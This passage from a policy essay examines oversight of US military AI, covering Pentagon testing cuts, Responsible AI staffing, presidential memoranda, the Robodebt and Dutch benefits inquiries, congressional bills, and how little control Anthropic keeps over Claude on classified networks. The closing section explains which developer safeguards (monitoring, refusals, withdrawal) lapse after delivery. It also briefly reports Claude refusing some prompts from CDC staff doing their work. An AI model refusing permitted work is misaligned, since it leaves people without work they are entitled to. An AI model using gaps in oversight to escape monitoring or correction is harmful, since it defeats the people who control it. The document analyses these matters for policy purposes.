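An experiment that she described to Rozenshtein and colleagues shows what a lawyer who is brought in late may miss. Lisa Shay and other researchers asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that would find speeding violations in the same real driving data. One group was to apply the letter of the law and another its intent, while the third received detailed specifications. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted, whether two offences within a few miles were really one, and whether the weather mattered. Speed limits are among the most precise laws. The rule that expected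 civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage leaves far more for a programmer to decide, and a lawyer who sees only the finished system may not know that those decisions were made.

Rozenshtein suggested that a lawyer might still be relieved to have such a system, because a model trained on good targeting decisions could follow the law more reliably than a human officer, and its makers could keep improving it. The US government argues that machines might eventually cause fewer civilian casualties, since they do not get tired or see their friends die, and Deeks thinks this argument is reasonable. But a lawyer can rely on it for a particular system only if somebody has tested that system.

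### The weapons testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether weapons work and oversees realistic trials before a weapon reaches the troops. In principle, this check is the best suited to an opaque system, because testers can measure what the system does, within the limits of any testing, without following its reasoning.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office later regained some posts and had 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

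The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of about a third. Staff cuts do not explain all of this, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But authorised civilian posts fell by almost two thirds, so the number of programmes per post rose from roughly two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they now covered more weapons, often outside their own fields. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not identify a case where this had happened.

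The cuts matter for AI in particular. Military Times reported that the office abolished its directorate for emerging technologies, although it also created new cyber and space units and staffed them faster than most of its other units. The office also oversees only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track purchasing scheme called the middle tier of acquisition. Hegseth has defended the general approach by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He means that troops are also in danger when new equipment arrives late. That is a fair point about a weapon with visible faults, which troops can report and work around, but it is less persuasive for a targeting model whose mistakes look the same as its successes until somebody checks the target.

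Secrecy makes this office's work more expensive too. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace to do so. It also asked whether the Pentagon should have its own store of digital test data, because the testers rely on one managed by a contractor.

### Inspectors general, privacy offices and the privacy board

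An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking from within an agency and also reports to Congress. The law gives inspectors general broad access to their agencies' records. The secretary of defense can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general if it would expose certain secrets, such as operational plans, but has to tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

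The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) made two recommendations to that office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI. When the evaluation was published, the inspector general had verified that the office had carried out one, and management had agreed to act on the other. The evaluation dealt with how the office governs and buys AI, a familiar subject for auditors. Finding out whether a particular targeting model is reliable would take different skills, and probably a team that could run the model.

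Civil-liberties and privacy offices review how their agencies treat people's data and rights. Patel writes that these offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. In July 2025 she described sweeping cuts to oversight staff across the administration. The chief AI officers at the main security agencies could provide another check, but they must both promote AI and make sure it is tested and respects rights. An officer whose superiors want faster adoption has an obvious reason to put promotion first.

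The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch, has more distance from the agencies, and its members can read classified material. But its remit is counter-terrorism, so most military targeting falls outside it. The board has reviewed some programmes that use AI, including facial recognition at airports. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving one member and no quorum. Deeks has suggested a similar expert board for security AI. Patel supports the idea, but thinks the existing board would need a much larger mission and budget to do the job.

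### Three people for Responsible AI

The Pentagon calls its effort to make its AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which has a Responsible AI Division, writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to carry it out.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division. The services' own Responsible AI staff were also watching, but officials thought that the true number of uses was probably higher, and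 an office cannot check systems that it does not know about.

The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four had no requirements for their system that matched the department's Responsible AI principles, four had not identified its operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and nine of the ten respondents had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. But according to Bot Mutiny,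 the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where outsiders can see least.

The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology. Officials described the division's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing, and reducing policy barriers. These aims conflict when a system that commanders want tests badly, and three people working under the official in charge of new technology are poorly placed to stop such a system.

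The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contains the most detailed rules that the US government has published for its own national security AI. It accompanied President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25.

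The framework banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also banned the use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the system had undergone rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Other uses counted as "high-impact", such as using software that strongly influenced whether officials classified someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using such a system, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks in writing, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. The agency also had to take steps against automation bias and, where feasible, get a review from someone who had not helped to develop the system. Weapons with autonomous functions stayed under Directive 3000.09.

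One provision addressed the lawyers' problem with training data. An agency that could not access the data had to get a description from the supplier. It then had to record, as far as practicable, where the data came from, whether they suited the task and how the agency would measure errors. Lawyers could have reviewed this record, though much of it would have relied on what the supplier told the agency.

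Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact systems each year. This filled a gap, because the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory that civilian agencies submit, according to GAO. An inspector with such a list can choose which systems to examine without waiting for a complaint. Agencies did not have to publish the inventories, so Patel proposed that they release unclassified summaries.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". That wording almost certainly covers the framework and, with it, the inventories. The administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single suppliers.

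NSPM-11 forbids the use of security AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It orders standard testing methods and plans for an AI test range, but has no list of high-impact uses and no inventory requirement of its own. It left detailed rules, including reporting requirements, to a new policy due within 90 days, by early September, and ordered a classified annex for sensitive issues. As of December 2026, no public version of the new policy appears to exist, so agencies may be following a policy that citizens cannot read.

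Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, assesses the change fairly favourably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, and makes the people who already hold authority accountable. The privacy group EPIC objects, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), that it gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights. The memorandum's text supports EPIC on this point, at least until the detailed policy appears.

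A chain of command can hold people to account, because a general can question a colonel and end his career. But the general has the same instructions as the colonel to adopt AI quickly, and may have approved the system in question. Nguyen himself recommends that Congress write the memorandum's main safeguards into law rather than leave everything to the executive.

Patel quotes Deeks's observation that the only substantive rules on the executive's use of security AI are those it has imposed on itself. Biden issued the 2024 rules without a vote in Congress, and his successor withdrew them in a single sentence. Because agencies never had to publish their inventories, outsiders cannot tell how many high-impact systems these included or whether any agency still keeps one.

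## What can a legislature find out, and what can it change?

A president acting alone can withdraw a predecessor's memorandum but cannot repeal a statute, which takes an act of Congress. Legislatures can also refuse funding and question ministers in public. Legislators need to know what the government's systems are doing to use these powers well, but they often find out late. In Australia and the Netherlands, official inquiries established how benefits systems had wronged large numbers of people, but only years after the first warnings from inside the government.

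### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, which critics named Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had understated their income. Software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. A person's entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for the year. If she did not supply old payslips, the software spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

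Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then lost her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she claimed benefit and truthfully reported no income. The software averaged the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income each time she claimed. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she would seem to have been overpaid A$425 each time. That adds up to a debt of A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, although she owed nothing.

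Averaging income is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have them. Any minister could have worked this out with simple arithmetic. The failure to understand it was organisational, because the officials who saw the problem could not stop the scheme, and those with the authority to do so did not ask about the problem or did not hear of it.

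A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not appear to allow debts based on averages, but the cabinet approved the scheme without knowing of this advice. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal overturned some debts on legal grounds. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few people outside the cases knew about them.

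A Senate committee recommended in 2017 that the government suspend the scheme until it had made the process fair, but the government carried on. A second Senate inquiry, which began in 2019, asked for the legal advice, and ministers refused to hand it over, claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest. The advice was the right document to ask for, but the senators had no practical way to get it. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. By then, according to a Federal Court judge, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

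The royal commission succeeded because it could compel officials to produce documents and testify, and because the government that set it up in 2022 had just defeated the party that ran the scheme. The executive sets up royal commissions, so this inquiry was possible only once ministers wanted the facts made public.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay whole years of childcare benefit over small faults, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of their own contribution. From 2013 it also used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of Dutch nationality as an indicator was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

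This affair involved an opaque model, but anybody could read the repayment rule that ruined families. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pursued the matter for years and received late and incomplete answers. In November 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, told the committee about her 2017 memo, which advised that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors had not followed the advice.

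In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the courts, and parliament itself, which had passed a harsh law. The government resigned the next month, but the consequence for the prime minister was brief, because his party again won the most seats in the March election.

Both inquiries reconstructed events from the memos and testimony of staff who had understood what was wrong. An inquiry into a neural network may find no memo like Palmen's, because nobody on the staff knew why the model flagged certain people. The inquiry would then have to rely on whatever logs and test results the agency had kept.

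### What Congress knows about AI in the Iran war

The US Congress has not yet held an inquiry of this kind into military AI. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, both leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told reporters that they lacked a clear picture of how the military was using it. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, the Republican chair, Mike Rogers, said Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike, and added, "My plate is full already. I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and that he would push for classified briefings.

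Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was sure that a human was always in the loop. He may be right, but if the chair lacks the information to confirm this, the committee as a whole probably can't confirm it either.

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March and again on 6 July. In the second letter, she complained that the Pentagon had still given Congress no meaningful account of its contracts or safeguards. In May, the Pentagon had announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, on terms that allow any lawful operational use. Warren requested the full contracts and asked whether the department used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. She set a deadline of 20 July, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no public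 reply.

Part of the answer had come out a month earlier in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok model had contributed to work in the Maven targeting software, and that the military had used this to send over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Pentagon can evidently describe some of this work in public when it has a reason to. The declaration did not cover how often the software was wrong or what the officers did to check it.

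### Reports that a model drafts

Congress also learns about the Pentagon from reports that the department must submit by law. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO figures showing that their number rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. The department now writes some of them with AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom the Pentagon's AI office reports, said he could load the relevant papers into a model and in five hours get a draft that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official said his team had used AI to produce its best report in five years.

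The savings in staff time could be large. If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 140 people full time, and at five hours each they would occupy three or four. Many of these reports are probably routine, and they are more useful to Congress when they are clear and arrive on time.

Writing a report for Congress forces somebody in the department to find out the answer to Congress's question. An official who spends weeks on a report about failed tests may discover that two offices count failures differently, or that one has no records. An AI model that drafts the report from a folder of papers will summarise what is in the folder, and may get some of it wrong. If the report is about an AI system, Congress receives one model's summary of another model's performance. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring a named official to certify the figures and attach the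 data behind them.

### Access, expertise, time and political will

Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance, but their staff need one, and the executive can choose to tell only a handful of congressional leaders about its most sensitive programmes. Congress also relies heavily on the executive to know what to ask for, a problem that Ashley Deeks and others discussed at an event covered in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Patel reports Deeks's argument that legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, what part such a weapon played in civilian deaths, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence assessment. Without that information, they might investigate the wrong incidents or none at all.

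More access would not help legislators who could not understand what they saw. Before AI, a committee could question the people who planned a strike. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning brought together many people with different expertise, who checked one another's work. Software may account for the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

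Legislators can ask whether the software works without understanding how it reaches its results. Just Security reports that in early testing Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. A member of Congress with no training in machine learning can understand those figures and ask for the current ones. In the Robodebt case, a single worked example would have been enough to show that the system did not work.

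Legislators have less time than it appears from outside. Fourteen hundred reports a year from one department amount to between five and six every working day. Rogers was complaining about a real burden, although he had more power than anyone else to decide what his committee did.

A lack of political will seems to be the most serious obstacle, since Congress can hire experts and a determined majority can usually force some disclosure. Patel notes Deeks's concern that Congress may have little interest in oversight because both parties regard AI as the key to competing with China. In April 2026, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that Congress was far from passing any limits, though advocates had noticed more interest in recent weeks. Party loyalty matters too, because a committee's majority controls its subpoenas and a letter from one opposition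 senator creates no legal duty to answer. Australia's experience also suggests that political will is the main obstacle, since the damaging documents came out after a change of government.

### Hearings, money and the annual defence bill

Hearings put officials on the record. At one in March, Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials that Congress had set no clear legal framework for the use of AI in lethal operations and needed to set one before the military bought many more of these systems. Hearings on nominees give senators more leverage, because they can refuse to confirm someone who will not answer. Senator Elissa Slotkin used such a hearing to press the administration's nominees about AI, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). But a question in a hearing gets only a few minutes, and a witness can promise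 to reply later in writing.

Withholding money can be more effective. In late 2025 Congress wanted unedited videos of American air strikes in the Caribbean, so the 2026 defence bill included a condition withholding a substantial part of Hegseth's travel budget until he released them to Congress. The Washington Times (2025) reported in mid-December that he was due to give the videos to the armed services committees that day. The condition covered particular recordings that lawmakers knew existed. A similar condition could cover a targeting system's logs, as long as the system keeps logs and Congress knows what they contain.

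Congress can also forbid spending on a use of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Valerie Foushee offered in June, combines such a ban with a duty to report. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to review the risks of the department's advanced AI and report the results to Congress, then 30 days to publish an unclassified summary. The Pentagon could not spend money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or on any advanced system that the secretary found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. Because the second ban depends on the secretary's own finding, a secretary who wanted to keep a system could decline to make that finding, but he would first have to set criteria and testing rules, and Congress could hold him to those.

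The most important bill for making such rules is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorises spending for the Pentagon each year. Separate appropriations acts provide the money. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass every year. A senator who could never get a vote on a separate AI bill may be able to attach its main provisions to this one. Congress can also use each year's act to correct an earlier rule that has not worked.

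### What the 2026 act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of which promote its adoption. Basumallik and colleagues identify several that could help Congress learn about how the Pentagon governs its AI systems.

Section 1061 covers waivers of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. When the department waives the directive's requirements for a weapon, it must now send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration. The act for 2025 already required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The section does not require a further notice if a waiver outlasts its expected term, which Basumallik and colleagues see as a gap. A larger gap concerns software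 such as Maven, which proposes targets to an officer. If the directive's approval process does not cover such software, the Pentagon needs no waiver to use it, and Congress gets no notice.

Section 1533 comes closer to covering that software. It requires a team of senior technology officials to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, covering their performance, testing, documentation and ethical compliance. The team has until June 2027 to finish it, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers release new models several times a year, so the Pentagon may have replaced some of these systems more than once by then. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone, which gives Congress regular chances to ask about delays.

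The act counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Popular office chatbots will easily qualify, but a specialised model that 20 people use to propose targets might not, even though its errors could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and they want Congress to ask how the department will assess those systems.

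Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the department for much more capable AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no budget or staff and needs to meet only once every three months. By the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked for a staff briefing on it in March. Basumallik and colleagues think that steady interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the committee's work going.

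Lawfare highlights Section 6602, which requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as the efficacy, safety and accountability of its AI. The intelligence committees could find these records very useful if they ask to see them.

These provisions mostly require the executive to write its own standards and report on its progress. Congress set no maximum error rate and no minimum amount of human review. Fixed limits could soon be out of date, as Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge, but without any limits, the committees will find it hard to say that the Pentagon has failed.

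### Targeting software in the 2027 bill

Congress has gone further in the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. By mid-October the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December the two chambers released new versions, which still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The targeting rules below come from the summer versions. They will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in a bill that both chambers pass and the president signs.

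The House version addressed the gap around Maven by requiring the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomous weapons to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this covers operational planning, developing targets, recommending attacks, and weaponeering, which means choosing the weapon for each target. Clark called it a "big change". The Pentagon would have to write rules on human responsibility, testing, training, and keeping records that let an investigator trace what a system did. It would also have to specify procedures for identifying the commander responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

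The House let the Pentagon decide most of the content of these rules and gave it a year. President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI had already ordered the directive updated within 90 days, so the Pentagon could meet much of the House's demand with a document it was writing anyway.

The Senate committee wrote more of the rules itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework in which operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to test covered systems in realistic conditions and keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Just Security reports that Section 1647 of this version covered AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require staff to learn how to question and override the systems' outputs. The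 committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The Senate committee wanted systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The data are easy to keep, but nobody can write down a neural network's logic in a form that an investigator could follow. The Pentagon could still record the model's version, inputs, output and confidence level, as well as what the officer saw, how long he looked at it and what he decided. Regulations that listed these items would give a later inquiry much better evidence than a requirement to record "logic", which a contractor might satisfy with a printout of feature scores.

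The Senate framework also relied on the Pentagon's weapons testing office, which had already lost most of its civilian posts. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the office and on a repository for test data. The repository would be welcome, but the office also needs staff who can use the data.

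Even the stronger summer provisions had gaps. Just Security found that the Senate's AI bills did not systematically require the Pentagon to assess in advance how a system might harm civilians, or to review its role in strikes that harmed them. The bills also did not address the speed of targeting. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli strikes in Iran over 40 days, an average of about one every 3.4 minutes. A rule that an officer must be able to intervene offers little protection if targets arrive faster than the staff can check them.

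### Senator Slotkin's three bans

Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it. The secretary of defense could waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the system made no more errors than a trained human operator.

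Critics disagreed about whether the bill was strict enough. Responsible Statecraft quoted one who objected that the bill, like the Pentagon's directive, demanded "appropriate" human judgement without defining the word. He thought this loophole would probably make it meaningless. Another considered the exceptions very strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress.

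In June, Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that she expected her bill to be part of the Senate committee's starting text, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties. The committee adopted the three bans and, according to Just Security, dropped the waiver. Most of the committee's wider framework came from a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Arms Control Association considers its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival bills. Still, a Republican majority accepted limits that Democrats had written, which is better evidence of political will than anything Congress had produced by April.

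The bans would change little about how the military used AI in Iran. Maven proposes targets and an officer approves them, so no autonomous weapon kills without human authorisation. A ban works best on a use that is easy to recognise and almost everyone opposes, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear missile. The rules on testing and records matter more for targeting software, which the military values and will keep using.

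### Deeks's framework statute

Deeks wants Congress to set lasting rules for all high-risk national security AI instead of adding provisions each year. According to Patel, Deeks's proposed framework statute would restrict how the executive uses these systems and require it to report on them and notify Congress of certain decisions. The statute would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control and create a joint House and Senate committee on AI.

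Deeks takes the duties to report and notify from existing law. Before the CIA begins a covert action, the president must normally approve it in writing and inform the intelligence committees. In exceptional cases he may tell only eight congressional leaders. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of certain risky cyber operations. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. He must withdraw them after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress authorises them to stay.

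These laws let Congress learn of secret or sudden actions without first having to suspect them. They also make clear who is responsible, because a president who has signed an approval cannot easily claim later that he knew nothing about it. A similar law for AI might require the secretary of defense to sign an approval before the military first uses a model to propose human targets, and to tell the congressional committees how well the model did in tests.

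Patel agrees that reporting would be an improvement, but objects that these models assume separate, identifiable actions. Covert operations and troop deployments have a beginning, but a system that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background, taking in data and producing a stream of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which recommendations warrant a notice. Patel also asks whether legislators would need to see the data, an inventory of the outputs, case studies or simulations, and whether they and their staff could evaluate any of it.

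The objection is strong against a duty to report every output. At the pace of the first day in Iran, Congress would receive more than 1,000 notices in 24 hours and could read almost none of them. The objection is weaker if the duty covers officials' decisions about the system, such as adopting a model for a new purpose, replacing it with a new version, lowering the confidence level at which it proposes a target, or reducing the number of people who check its proposals. Each happens on a particular day, and someone has to approve it. Congress could require notice of those decisions, prompt reports of serious failures, and regular statistics on how the system performs the rest of the time.

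Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill takes roughly this approach. It would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance, and to notify Congress. They could delay the notice if immediate disclosure would endanger national security. The Reed–Coons bill would exempt some weapons from its reviews if the secretary judged them safer than the alternatives, provided he told Congress and Congress did not object. Both notices concern a use or a type of weapon, so nobody has to count individual outputs.

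The executive would still decide whether an event required a notice. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya beyond the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". An official who wanted to avoid a notice could describe a new targeting model as a routine software update. A precise statute would leave less room for this. For example, it could count any change to a model's weights as a new version, and require the department to repeat a fixed set of tests and report the results if the error rate changed by more than a stated amount.

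Someone in Congress also has to understand the notices, and the joint committee might help with that. At present, the armed services, intelligence, judiciary and appropriations committees in both chambers each see part of the government's security AI. A single committee could hire engineers with security clearances and follow the same system from purchase to use. Patel would also have Congress set minimum staffing for the agencies' oversight offices and create direct channels from those offices to the committees, which would give the committees sources inside the agencies.

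In 1946 Congress gave a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy unusually wide powers over another secret and highly technical programme. Its members came to know far more about nuclear weapons than the rest of Congress. But the committee also became a leading promoter of nuclear power, and critics thought it too close to the agency it oversaw. Congress abolished it in 1977. From the start, a joint committee on AI would face the same pressure to promote what it oversaw, since many of the members keenest to join would probably be those who most want the military to have more AI.

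## What control does a developer keep once the military has its model?

Congress has set few firm limits on how the military uses AI, and for about a year some of the clearest limits in force were terms in a supplier's contract. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both conditions. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal. The lawsuits also revealed that a developer can do little to control its model after delivery.

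### Six means of control

A developer that runs its model as an online service can control it in six ways. The developer can train the model to behave as it wants, and can make it refuse certain requests through training or separate filters. It can monitor what customers ask for and prohibit some uses in its usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may do. It can also update the model and withdraw access from a customer who breaks the rules.

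Most of these controls require access to the computers on which the model runs, and Anthropic has no such access on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, sets out facts that neither side disputed. Once Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government version, Claude Gov, has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

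| Means of control | Developer's own online service | Classified network, as with Claude | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer can retrain and replace the model | Fixed on delivery | Users can retrain the model |
| Refusals | Developer can tighten or loosen them | Trained-in refusals remain | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring | Developer can see prompts | Developer sees nothing | Developer sees nothing |
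| Usage policy | Developer can close an account | Developer has only its rights under a contract | Developer has only its rights under a licence |
| Updates | Developer decides | Pentagon decides whether to install them | Users decide whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Developer can only withhold later versions | Developer can only withhold later versions |

Many of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. The company had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems. The government offered no contrary evidence in court and itself relied on part of the declaration, but a check by an independent engineer would be stronger evidence.

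Suppose an analyst on a classified network uploads the phone-location records of 50,000 Americans and asks Claude which of them attended two protests. Claude might refuse, if its training covers such a request. If it complies, the safeguard may record a high risk score that Anthropic never sees. The analyst has probably broken the usage policy, but the company doesn't know, so it can't complain. If a whistle-blower told the company, it could sue or end the contract, but the delivered model would keep answering questions.

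Refusals trained into a model remain after delivery because they are part of its weights. But the developer has to choose the model's behaviour in advance, and the prompt alone often doesn't show whether a judge has issued a warrant or a commander has approved an attack. Customers can also press for changes. In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency do its work.

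A delivered Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to change its behavior because it cannot patch the old one like ordinary software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The developer's strongest remaining threat is to withhold the next version. Withholding it takes months to have much effect, because the old model keeps working and falls behind only gradually, and it has little effect if a rival will supply something as good.

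### Integrators and downloadable weights

Developers often have no direct dealings with the officials who use their models. Claude reached government agencies through Palantir from November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a copy of an earlier decision in the California case. The companies that put Claude on the Pentagon's systems agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If an officer breaks that policy, the developer may therefore have to raise this with a contractor, which has its own reasons to keep the military happy.

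A developer that cannot see prompts also depends on the integrator to learn how the military uses its model. It has few ways to find out except by asking, and asking can be held against it. During a military operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor about the use of Claude, which the Pentagon took as questioning whether the use was proper. The court found nothing in the record showing whether the executive was concerned about the model's abilities, the operation's morality or legality, or something else. The Pentagon identified no attempt to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to it. The government still cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

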